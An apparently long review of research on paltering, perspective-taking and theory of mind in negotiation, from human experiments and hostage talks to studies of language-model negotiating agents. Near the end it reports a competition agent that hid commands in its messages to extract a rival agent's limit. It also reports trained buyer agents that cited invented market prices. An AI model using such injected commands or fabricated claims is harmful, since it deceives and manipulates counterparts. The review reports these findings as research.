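Negotiators can also respond to a direct question by paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, a seller whose car has twice failed to start might answer a question about past problems by truthfully saying that it started easily last week in freezing weather. Paltering depends even more on understanding the other person than ordinary lying does, because the deceiver has to predict what the listener will conclude from the answer.

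Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, also seems to be common. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. About 52 per cent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 57 per cent who said they misled people by omission and 21 per cent who said they made false statements. Almost a third thought of their paltering as honest, but only 5 per cent thought the same of their false statements.

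This survey of executives needs more caution than the paper's other studies. Other researchers have accused one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in different papers, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors on the paltering paper say that she helped to collect data for the survey but not for the other studies. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, does not know. Their statements appear on Many Co-Authors' web page *Living #49*, and Todd Rogers has posted the survey data online. The statements are not an independent check of the data, but they give no reason to doubt the experiments in particular.

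In the first experiment, 550 people online imagined selling the car with the starting problem. Half could choose between telling the truth and paltering, and half between telling the truth and lying outright. A sale earned them $1. The truth gave them a 30 per cent chance of a sale, the palter 60 per cent and the lie 80 per cent. Although the lie was more likely to produce a sale, only 55 per cent of those who could lie did so, compared with 71 per cent of those who could palter. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical, at 4.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.1 for the lie.

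A second experiment examined whether paltering works face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of land that would be worth far more if the buyer could develop it commercially. Each asked the buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, about plans for commercial development. Some buyers admitted they had such plans, some lied and said they would build housing, and some paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." The sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept, and later learned the truth.

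| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Lowest acceptable price | Buyer's honesty, once the seller knew the truth (1 to 7) | Change in willingness to negotiate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 | −0.3 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 | −2.1 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 | −2.1 |

Paltering misled almost as many sellers as lying did and lowered their prices by nearly as much. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they found out about the deception, after which paltering damaged the relationship just as much as lying. In a follow-up, 155 people read about a similar negotiation, and paltering and lying again did about equal damage. The damage was smaller than in the first experiment, with willingness to negotiate again averaging about 3.4 for both, compared with 4.2 for an honest buyer. In both experiments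 the researchers made sure that the deception came to light. In ordinary negotiations it may not, so the expected damage to a palterer's reputation also depends on the chance of discovery.

In the second experiment, the researchers' buyers followed a script. In a later experiment, 98 pairs of participants negotiated over similar land in an online chat, and the researchers told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. Among pairs who made a deal, buyers told to palter earned $1.6 million more. But 7 of their 47 negotiations ended in impasse, compared with 1 of 51 for buyers told to answer honestly. Counting the negotiations that failed, the two groups earned almost the same on average, $10.6 million and $10.5 million.

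On average, paltering hurt the sellers without helping the buyers. Every deal in this exercise created $22 million of value, so the averages imply that sellers made about $11 million when the buyer was told to be honest and about $8 million when the buyer was told to palter. This conclusion relies on just eight failed negotiations, and the eight-minute time limit may have made evasive answers more likely to end in impasse than in a longer negotiation.

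Rogers and colleagues also argue that palterers fail to foresee how badly their targets will judge them. When sellers in the online chat learned the truth, they rated the honesty of buyers told to palter at 2.8 out of 7, while those buyers rated themselves at 5.0. But sellers also rated buyers told to be honest lower than those buyers rated themselves, at 4.6 compared with 6.1. The gap was larger for paltering, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .08). Ten of the buyers told to be honest had paltered anyway, which makes the comparison less clear.

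In a separate experiment, 258 people judged the same palter about a used car. On a seven-point scale, those playing the seller rated it at 3.4 for ethics and those playing the deceived buyer at 2.5. The sellers were more lenient, but their rating was still below the middle of the scale. They seem to have known that they were doing something wrong but underestimated how wrong the other person would think it.

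Asking a direct question makes paltering look worse. When 255 people imagined paltering about a car's engine, they rated their own ethics at 2.7 if the buyer had asked about the engine and at 3.4 if the buyer had only mentioned it. A question may also make the palter easier to notice because, as Warwick Business School points out, evasion is easier to detect when people expect a direct answer. A seller of land who notices that the buyer has described past projects instead of future plans can ask again. The buyer must then choose between the truth, an obvious evasion and an outright lie. Many would probably lie. In the first car experiment, 55 per cent of people were willing to lie when they had no misleading truth to offer, although in that experiment the lie also paid more than the palter.

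## Evidence from real negotiations and disputes

Most of the evidence so far comes from students and online volunteers with little to lose. People with more at stake seldom let researchers watch them. Rackham and Carlisle (1978) point out in *The Effective Negotiator* that both parties have to agree to an observer, whose presence can disturb a delicate situation. Researchers who do get access can rarely tell negotiators how to behave, so they have to compare people who already behave differently and who may differ in other ways too.

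### How skilled negotiators behave

Rackham and Carlisle's observations come from a research programme at Huthwaite, a company that sells negotiation training. According to Huthwaite's *The Behaviour of Successful Negotiators*, the researchers studied 49 skilled negotiators over 103 sessions. Seventeen negotiated for unions, twelve negotiated for management, eleven negotiated contracts, and nine did other work. To count as skilled, a negotiator needed good ratings from both sides, a record of significant success, and few agreements that later broke down. The comparison group, which Huthwaite calls "average", consisted of negotiators who did not meet all three criteria and others whose records the researchers did not know.

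Observers counted how often each negotiator did certain things. The figures below come from Huthwaite International's *Developing effective negotiation skills*.

| Behaviour | Skilled | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information (share of all behaviour) | 21.3% | 9.6% |
| Checking understanding (share of all behaviour) | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Summarizing (share of all behaviour) | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Reasons given for each argument | 1.8 | 3.0 |
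| Irritating self-praise, such as "generous offer" (per hour of speaking) | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Immediate counterproposals (per hour of speaking) | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Seeking information and checking understanding together made up 31 per cent of what skilled negotiators did and 14 per cent of what average ones did. Skilled negotiators also used fewer arguments, tending to give one reason and add another only when the first was starting to fail. Huthwaite's explanation is that a counterpart who hears five reasons will attack the weakest. This fits Maaravi and colleagues' finding that easily disputed reasons can lower a buyer's offer.

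The comparison cannot show that asking questions made the negotiators successful. Part of the difference may come from how "skilled" was defined. Someone whom the other side rates as effective is probably a good listener, and someone whose agreements hold up in practice has probably checked what both sides meant by them. Huthwaite itself says that more checking is to be expected given its third criterion. Bargaining power could also explain some of the results, since a negotiator with good alternatives is freer to ask questions and has less need to give many reasons.

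The "average" group makes the figures harder to interpret. In another document, Huthwaite International describes the group's members as experienced negotiators with moderately successful records, which would make them a better comparison than people with unknown records. The observers had also discussed each negotiator's plans beforehand, so they may have formed expectations about what they would see. In at least twenty cases, the parties asked the observers to leave, so the sample omits some of the tensest negotiations.

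Some questions serve purposes other than learning what the counterpart thinks. Huthwaite also recommends asking questions to control the discussion, gain breathing space and leave the other side less time to think. Its observation closest to perspective-taking is that average negotiators seldom planned for options the other side might raise, but Huthwaite calls this an impression and collected no systematic data on it.

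### Police and hostage-takers

Police forces often record their negotiations with hostage-takers, so researchers can study these high-stakes talks. In *Interaction patterns in crisis negotiations*, Giebels and Taylor (2009) examined 25 of these cases, comparing hostage-takers from low-context cultures, where people tend to say explicitly what they mean, with those from high-context cultures, where more of the meaning depends on the relationship and the situation.

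Low-context hostage-takers used persuasive arguments more often than high-context ones. They were also more likely to respond to the police negotiator's arguments by compromising, and in the second half of a negotiation they tended to answer arguments with arguments. They made more threats, especially early on, but high-context hostage-takers were more likely to answer a threat with a threat. Reasoned argument may therefore work better on some people than on others. But the two groups may have differed in more than culture. For example, some hostage-takers may have been speaking a second language or had different reasons for taking hostages.

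Giebels and colleagues (2017), in *The Cultural Dimension of Uncertainty Avoidance Impacts Police-Civilian Interaction*, analysed 53 simulated negotiations from a training exercise. Dutch and German police negotiators each spoke to one German and one Dutch student, who played a person barricaded in a building. The researchers expected Germans, who on average are less comfortable with uncertainty, to respond better to formal language and references to law and procedure. When officers used these, they and the German students came to frame the situation more similarly. There was no such link with the Dutch students. The researchers assigned the students to officers, but the officers chose their own words, so the result for wording is only a correlation. The exercise also stopped after fifteen minutes and measured how well the two sides' framing matched, not whether the student surrendered.

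In *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome* (2008), Taylor and Thomas studied matching at the level of single words in transcripts of nine American hostage negotiations, four of which ended peacefully through negotiation. They used a computer program to measure how much each side used 18 categories of words, such as prepositions, negations and words for positive emotion. They then calculated how closely the two sides' use of each category was correlated, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.46 in the four successful negotiations and 0.05 in the other five.

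The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 18 word categories as separate cases when there were only nine incidents. Matching from one turn to the next was also almost the same in both groups (0.05 and 0.04), so the transcripts give little support to the advice to echo the other person's last remark.

Matching might help bring about a peaceful ending, or it might just be a sign that one is likely. A hostage-taker who is ready to come out will discuss how to do it, so both sides will use the same kinds of words. Taylor and Thomas found that hostage-takers tended to follow the police negotiator's style in the successful cases, while the police tended to follow the hostage-taker's in the failures. This could mean that good negotiators lead the conversation, but a person who has already decided to cooperate is also easier to lead. If matching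 only reflected an approaching agreement, it should have risen towards the end of the successful cases. It did in two of the four. In all five failures it swung between high and low, perhaps because the two sides kept returning to a struggle for control.

Experiments offer some support for a causal effect. Muir and colleagues told people in an online negotiation to copy each other's words, and they write that deliberate mimicry leads to better outcomes. But the effect probably depends on what people match. In the hostage negotiations that failed, the two sides matched each other's negations and references to the past. Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation* describes "antagonistic style matching", as when two people shout similar accusations at the same volume. Still, even hostile matching may sometimes help. Taylor and Thomas cite Daniel Druckman's research on talks between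 Spain and the United States about military bases. Positive turning points were associated with both delegations being equally tough, and a crisis was more likely when one was much tougher than the other.

### Offering money for something sacred

In the job exercise, a large enough bonus could always make up for lost holiday, but in some disputes people hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade for any material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested how people react when such a trade is proposed. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

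All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers classed people as "moral absolutists" if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the compromise. Moral absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

Each person then read about a hypothetical peace deal that would have created two states. A randomly chosen third read only about the compromise. Another third read about the same compromise with an added benefit for their side, and the rest read about it with a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group took part in two such experiments, and the table shows one from each.

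| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
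| Refugees | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees may settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free from fear of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognizes the right of return |

The added benefit made opponents of the compromise who did not hold the issue sacred less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as a bargaining theorist would expect. It made the absolutists, who did hold the issue sacred, angrier and more supportive of violence, even when the benefit was peace and security instead of money.

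The symbolic concession reduced the absolutists' opposition. It roughly halved the odds that students felt intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees said they would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of strong support for a violent response by three quarters.

The researchers assigned the deals at random, so they can attribute these changes to the deals. But they could not choose who held sacred values, so absolutists may also have been more religious or more politically active than the others, and one of those differences might explain why the added benefit offended them.

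People who read about the symbolic concessions were no more confident that the deal would work. This makes it less likely that they were responding to the concessions' practical value. For example, Palestinians might have more reason to trust Israel to leave the West Bank if it renounced its claim to the territory. A more serious limit is that nobody had to accept or reject anything, and someone who is less disgusted by a deal may still vote against it.

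Ginges and colleagues also predicted that larger incentives would cause more outrage, but each of their experiments included only one incentive. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes some evidence from 2005, when researchers asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. In interviews, people explained that a large payment would make the bomber seem to have acted for money. Atran (2018), writing for the Library of Social Science, says studies with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians have also found that material offers can backfire.

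Moral reframing does not address this problem, because the offer itself gives offence, however the negotiator words it. To avoid giving offence, a negotiator has to know which issues the counterpart will not trade for material gain. Atran and Axelrod found that policymakers readily called their own values sacred but often failed to appreciate that their opponents had sacred values too.

### What leaders said

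In early 2007, Atran, Axelrod and a colleague put similar deals to Israeli and Palestinian leaders. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he refused more firmly: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. The interviewers asked Binyamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, whether he would consider a two-state solution if all the major Palestinian factions recognized the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, but also wanted changes to Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

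Atran and Axelrod conclude that leaders react to material offers much as the public does, but treat a symbolic concession as a condition for serious talks instead of a substitute for them. This evidence is much weaker than that from the survey experiments, because it comes from conversations with a few politicians who had reasons to sound firm. Still, the leaders' answers point to an offer that the surveys left out, one that combines a symbolic concession with a material benefit.

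Germany's reparations to Israel followed that order. In 1951 Israel badly needed money, but it refused to consider reparations until Germany publicly expressed contrition for the murder of Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then gave a speech that acknowledged the Jews' immeasurable suffering but claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes. Atran and Axelrod call the speech half-hearted, but it was enough to start the process. By contrast, when Donald Rumsfeld apologized in 2004 for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, he also blamed it on a few soldiers, and many people in the Arab world dismissed the apology as insincere.

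Outsiders can also underestimate how hard a concession is for the people who have to make it. Atran and Axelrod suggest that France might win goodwill across the Muslim world by allowing headscarves in state schools. Most Americans would consider this a small concession, but in France it would conflict with a defining idea of equality. A mediator who had studied only the Muslim students' point of view would miss this conflict.

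### Two letters from Khrushchev

Advocates of perspective-taking in diplomacy often point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a private letter that, according to the annotated *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, vaguely proposed withdrawing the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade the island. The next morning a second letter also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The National Security Archive reports that American officials saw this as an ominous hardening of the Soviet position.

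Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev would now settle for less than he had publicly demanded. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, disagreed. He thought Khrushchev cared most about being able to say that he had saved Cuba from an invasion. If so, a promise not to invade might be enough. Kennedy's formal reply accepted the terms of the first letter and did not mention Turkey.

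Thompson had worked out what the other side needed, and the American reply offered it. But he was drawing on years of dealing with Khrushchev, which is closer to perspective-getting than to the imagination exercises psychologists have tested. It is also unclear how much credit he deserves. According to History News Network, people still dispute who first suggested answering the earlier letter. Robert Kennedy claimed the idea, while others have credited the president, Thompson or another adviser.

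The formal reply also contained only part of the offer. That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and repeated the promise not to invade. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, Dobrynin reports asking, "And what about Turkey?" Robert Kennedy replied that the president was willing to remove the missiles there within months but could not say so publicly. The introduction to Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962* lists this secret agreement alongside the public promise.

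Khrushchev therefore received both the public justification Thompson had identified and a version of the trade he had demanded in his second letter. He also faced a blockade and a possible invasion. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, Thompson had supported a blockade from early in the crisis. Historians still debate how much the promise about Turkey mattered, because Khrushchev may already have decided to withdraw when he learned of it. Because this is a single crisis and the withdrawal had several possible causes, nobody can say whether Thompson's insight would have been enough without the threat or the secret concession.

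### Why famous successes mislead

For years, the public record made the case for understanding the other side look stronger than it was. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), has a chapter on "the importance of placing ourselves in the other country's shoes". Theodore Sorensen, who prepared the book for publication after Kennedy's death, later admitted that he had removed the explicit deal over Turkey. Without it, readers could easily conclude that the Americans had succeeded by understanding Khrushchev and standing firm.

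Even a complete record would leave a problem of selection. Suppose leaders follow an expert's advice about their opponent in 20 crises and have no such advice in another 20, and half of the crises in each group end peacefully. The advice has made no difference, but a casebook of only the ten peaceful crises in which leaders followed it would make it look indispensable. To find out whether the advice helped, a historian would also need the crises in which experts read the opponent correctly but war followed, and those in which experts were wrong. American intelligence analysts misread Khrushchev before the missile crisis, judging in September 1962 that he was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba, partly because it would be out of keeping with past Soviet behaviour.

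Hindsight adds to the selection bias, because a reading of an opponent tends to look insightful only after it has worked. If Khrushchev had rejected Kennedy's reply, historians might now cite Thompson's advice as wishful thinking. The hostage research has less of this problem because Taylor and Thomas included negotiations that failed.

### Perspective-taking between China and the United States

Experiments on international disputes can avoid this kind of selection. Many scholars expect perspective-taking to reduce conflict because of the security dilemma, in which each state takes defensive measures that the other mistakes for preparations to attack. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that this expectation has influenced the foreign policy of recent Democratic US administrations.

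In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested perspective-taking with a survey experiment in China and the United States. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Perspective-taking often shifted people's policy preferences towards escalation instead of cooperation, and the effect depended on what they already believed. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that perspective-taking between the two countries can amplify conflict.

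These results resemble the reactive egoism that Epley and colleagues found among the fishing groups. Someone who already believes the other country is aggressive may imagine its plans in more detail and want to prepare for them. Someone who realizes the other country feels threatened might expect it to arm itself, and favour arming in response. Both explanations are speculative, but in the second, perspective-taking would lead to escalation even though it made people's beliefs more accurate.

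The participants were members of the public, not negotiators, but that may matter less than it seems. In an earlier analysis of 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary citizens, Kertzer found that political scientists overstate the differences between the two groups. A bigger difference from real negotiations may be that survey respondents can only imagine the other side's perspective. Kennedy could consult someone who knew Khrushchev and send his brother to talk to the Soviet ambassador, who asked about Turkey. A survey that let respondents question someone from the other country would show whether they still favoured escalation after hearing the answers.

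## Software negotiators with a known model of the other side

When someone negotiates badly, researchers can seldom tell whether that person misread the other side or understood it and failed to use that understanding. This is easier to tell with software, because researchers can control exactly what information a program has about the other side, rerun the negotiation hundreds of times, and compare the program's estimates of the other side's preferences with the ones they assigned.

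### Three ways to read an offer

Researchers divide theory of mind into orders. A negotiator with zero-order theory of mind predicts what the counterpart will do from past behaviour, without considering what the counterpart wants. A first-order negotiator also considers which goals would explain that behaviour. A second-order negotiator also considers what the counterpart will infer about the negotiator's own goals. The orders resemble the steps of level-k reasoning.

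De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, tested how much each order of theory of mind helps by having simulated agents play Colored Trails, a board game for research on negotiation. Two players start at the centre of a board of 25 coloured tiles. Each has four coloured chips and a goal tile at least three steps away, and neither knows the other's goal. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. A player earns 100 points for each step towards the goal, another 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. The players take turns proposing trades until one accepts or withdraws, and each loses a point every round.

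Suppose Ann's chips get her within one step of her goal and leave her with two spare grey chips, for a total of 300 points. She needs one white chip, and Ben has three. Swapping both greys for a white would bring her to 800 points. Ben opens by offering his grey chip for her black one.

If Ann has only zero-order theory of mind, she notices that Ben's offer lets him keep all his white chips, and she becomes less hopeful about any trade that takes one from him. With first-order theory of mind, she considers where Ben's goal might be. The trade would gain him 600 points if his goal were in the bottom right corner, but only 50 if it were in the bottom left, in which case he could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead. She concludes that his goal is probably in the bottom right, and looks for a trade that lets them both reach their goals. With second-order theory of mind, Ann also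 considers what Ben can learn from her offers. One possible offer would let him rule out five of the twelve tiles that could be her goal, and another would let him rule out only two. She can choose the first to help him find a good trade, or the second to keep him less certain of her goal.

In the simulations, two zero-order agents usually gained from trading, but they deadlocked if neither ever adjusted its offers. A first-order agent prevented the deadlock, although a stubborn zero-order counterpart then took most of the gain. A second-order agent did no better than a first-order agent against a zero-order counterpart, which draws no conclusions about anyone's goals and so cannot be informed or misled about them. A second-order agent usually won the larger share against a first-order counterpart, while two second-order agents divided the gain about evenly. De Weerd and colleagues report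 that people who played against the agents used second-order theory of mind without prompting if the agent could use it too.

### When experience is no guide

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) uses a later version of the game to test whether theory of mind matters more when circumstances keep changing. Two agents each make one offer to a third, which accepts the better offer or neither. Everyone's goals are visible, so the difficulty is predicting the rival's offer.

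When the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, theory of mind added little. After 1,000 practice games against a zero-order rival, a zero-order agent gained 14.8 points from negotiating and a first-order agent gained 16.8. When all three changed each game, zero-order agents gained nothing, while agents with theory of mind still made profitable trades.

The zero depends partly on how the researchers built these agents. Each agent kept a separate record for every exact board, so on a new board it had no record to use and assumed the third player would accept any offer. The zero-order agents in the 2015 simulations grouped offers by how many chips changed hands, and this crude rule was enough to find good trades on unfamiliar boards. Someone who has bought several houses is more like the 2015 agents, because some of that experience applies to the next purchase. Theory of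 mind probably helps more in unfamiliar negotiations, but by less than the 2022 simulations suggest.

More theory of mind did not always benefit the agents that had it. On the unchanging board, when both rivals had second-order instead of zero-order theory of mind, their gains fell from about 15 points to 14.4. The third player's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1, because each rival anticipated the other's offer and made a more generous one.

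### Knowing the other side's priorities without using them

The agents in Colored Trails calculate the best offer from whatever they believe. Language models have no such procedure, so they can describe a counterpart correctly and still bargain poorly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated car sales. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms, including the price, delivery date, warranty and trade-in allowance. Each side had its own randomly assigned priorities. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a list ranking the other's priorities as critical, important or flexible.

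Along with the list, informed agents received advice to demand something in return for things the counterpart badly needed and "never give them away for free". The table shows the average results of 100 negotiations in each condition, on a scale from 0, the worst outcome a side could accept, to 1, its ideal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Joint gain | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
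| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing both sides raised the joint gain from 1.096 to 1.148, but informing only the seller helped the buyer and left the seller worse off. The buyer's gain is too large to attribute to chance, though the seller's loss could be due to chance. Both averages seem to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, the buyer does about as well with an informed seller as with an uninformed one (0.56 and 0.57), and the seller's loss grows. In a repeat of the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiations failed no more often when the seller was informed. The buyer again gained 0.070, and the seller lost only 0.016. The safest conclusion is that sellers did not benefit from the information.

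Cosentino and colleagues examined the reasoning that the models wrote before each message and ruled out the possibility that informed buyers had overlooked the list of the seller's priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70 per cent of the priorities that these buyers attributed to the seller were correct. One buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, and cared little about the trade-in. This accuracy is a modest achievement, since the list was in the buyers' instructions at every turn.

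Sellers then moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted but got little in return. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who did not. The final price was much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

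The instructions may have encouraged this. The researchers told both sides that making a deal was important and that any deal above the reservation value was better than none. They had set that value at the worst permitted terms, so almost any deal qualified. A seller with another buyer waiting might have used the same information more aggressively.

The researchers also tried to remedy this by having each agent name a concession, a demand and a package combining the two before every offer. Informed pairs came no closer to an efficient deal, and the share who failed to agree went from 13 to 20 per cent, a difference that could be chance. In one negotiation, the buyer proposed a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then undid that trade by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000, although each proposal was sensible on its own.

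### Guesses that follow the guesser's own interests

Language models do worse when they have to work out the counterpart's priorities themselves. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations between agents from two unnamed model families. Each pair bargained over a job offer or a supply contract with five issues, each with five possible settlements. Both sides wanted the same thing on one issue. Almost all pairs (96.2 per cent) reached agreement.

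Only 0.7 per cent of the deals were efficient, meaning that no other package would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. The average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint gain. In 76.6 per cent of deals, the pair failed to choose the settlement that both liked best on the shared issue, a mistake that people make too. This figure includes deals that were one step away from the best option. A package drawn at random from those both sides would accept does equally well on this issue. The negotiators beat random packages on joint gain by only about four percentage points. Permission to mislead the counterpart made no clear difference, so lying does not explain the losses.

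Li and colleagues then asked a model to read the finished conversations and identify one side's priorities. The model named the top priority correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

A further test isolated the effect of the reader's own interests. The model read the same conversations in the role of an outside analyst with a stake in similar deals. It correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when the analyst's priorities matched the negotiator's, and 51.6 per cent of the time when they were reversed. Since the conversations were identical, the 15-point difference can only have come from the analyst's own stake. As with Eyal and colleagues' two-headed coin, a reader that assumes everyone is like itself will look perceptive whenever that is true. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating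 tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change it at all.

The researchers also had the model speak for one negotiator and say what the other believed that negotiator's top priority was. Its answer matched the other side's stated belief 72.5 per cent of the time, although that belief was right only 51.2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than they infer the other side's actual priorities. But one model answered for both sides, so a simpler explanation may be that it was good at predicting its own reading of the same text.

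### Predicting the next move

Training can narrow the gap between knowing what the other side wants and using that knowledge. Microsoft researchers Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, taught a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason in three steps: infer what the counterpart wants, choose an action, and anticipate the response. The training examples came from a much larger model, GPT-5.2. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, across two exercises in dividing goods, a price negotiation, and a five-issue job negotiation.

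| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small model, no extra training | 0.454 |
| Same model, only instructed to follow the three steps | 0.353 |
| Trained on examples of good moves | 0.500 |
| Trained on good moves and the reasoning behind them | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.567 |

The instruction alone made the model perform worse, most of all in the job negotiation, where its score fell from 0.476 to 0.221. Training on the reasoning as well as the moves improved its scores in all four exercises.

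Inferring preferences does not seem to explain most of this improvement. Training raised the model's accuracy in identifying the counterpart's preferences only slightly, from 62 per cent to between 63 and 71 per cent, but raised its accuracy in predicting their next action by about 30 percentage points, from about 54 per cent. Versions of the model that predicted the next action better also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences had little connection with results. This is a correlation, and accuracy about preferences varied so little that any benefit would have been hard to detect. But the pattern fits the car sales, where sellers knew what buyers wanted and still made poor offers. In the job exercise with two open issues, a candidate who knows that the recruiter cares about holiday still has to judge whether the recruiter will accept a full bonus in return for five days.

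Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, found another sign that accurate guesses are not enough. Six agents running on GPT-4.1 negotiated over a sports facility, and only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all of them. In 500 runs without explicit estimates of one another's preferences, all six agreed 37 per cent of the time.

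In one version, every agent kept a list of preferences that each counterpart might have and updated the probabilities after each offer and statement. Full agreement rose to 62 per cent. In another, the model simply guessed the counterparts' scores, and full agreement fell to 32 per cent, although the guesses were almost as accurate (an average squared error of 163, against 159 for the first version). A third version, which updated its estimates from offers alone, was the least accurate (189) but still reached 56 per cent. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the first version worked well because its errors were more even across the counterparts. That cannot explain why the third version reached full agreement more often than the guessing version, since its errors were the most uneven. Perhaps estimates that change step by step lead to steadier offers than fresh guesses do.

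### Learning not to give in

Models can also improve without training in theory of mind. Hua and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen3-4B on six exercises, mainly by rewarding them for good results. Their average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, which is about the same as the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Much of the change was in how the models handled their own position. In one purchasing exercise, 62 per cent of the original model's opening messages revealed its budget or the most it could pay. After training, almost none did. In another exercise, the original model hoped to pay $209 for an item listed at $275, opened with $209 and eventually paid the full price. The trained version opened at $150, turned down $250 and settled at $190. Some trained buyers also supported their offers with invented market prices.

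GPT-5.5, the most recent model in the comparison, averaged 0.708 without this training. Its advantage over the older GPT-4.1 was mainly in haggling over price. It scored 0.985 and 0.746 in the two price exercises, compared with 0.804 and 0.540 for GPT-4.1. In the five-issue job negotiation, the two models were almost level, at 0.590 and 0.588. The scores measure only the agent's own result, so they do not show whether GPT-5.5 found more joint gain. They suggest that a newer model can become much better at holding out for a price without becoming much better at negotiations that depend on trades.

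### Warmth, dominance and a stolen secret

The largest collection of software negotiations comes from *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In a competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for an agent, and the researchers ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model than most of those above. Another model rated each set of instructions for dominance and for warmth, which included showing empathy and understanding the other side's needs.

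Warm agents reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the tenancy and job negotiations they also earned more points overall. But they earned less per deal than colder agents did. Dominant agents earned more per deal but created less joint gain.

Comparing only completed deals may understate the benefit of warmth. If a warm agent closes deals that a colder one would have lost, more of its deals will be barely worth making, which lowers its average. The people who wrote warm instructions may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they prepared their agents.

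The agent that claimed the most value cheated by hiding commands in its messages that made its counterpart reveal what it was prepared to offer. Whenever the counterpart proposed anything worse than that, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" Counterparts rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents to deal with.

This agent profited from inside information while the informed car sellers did not, possibly because the agent's information was easier to use. A negotiator who knows what the counterpart will offer only has to hold out for it, but one who knows the counterpart's priorities still has to design a trade and get it accepted.

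### What carries over to people

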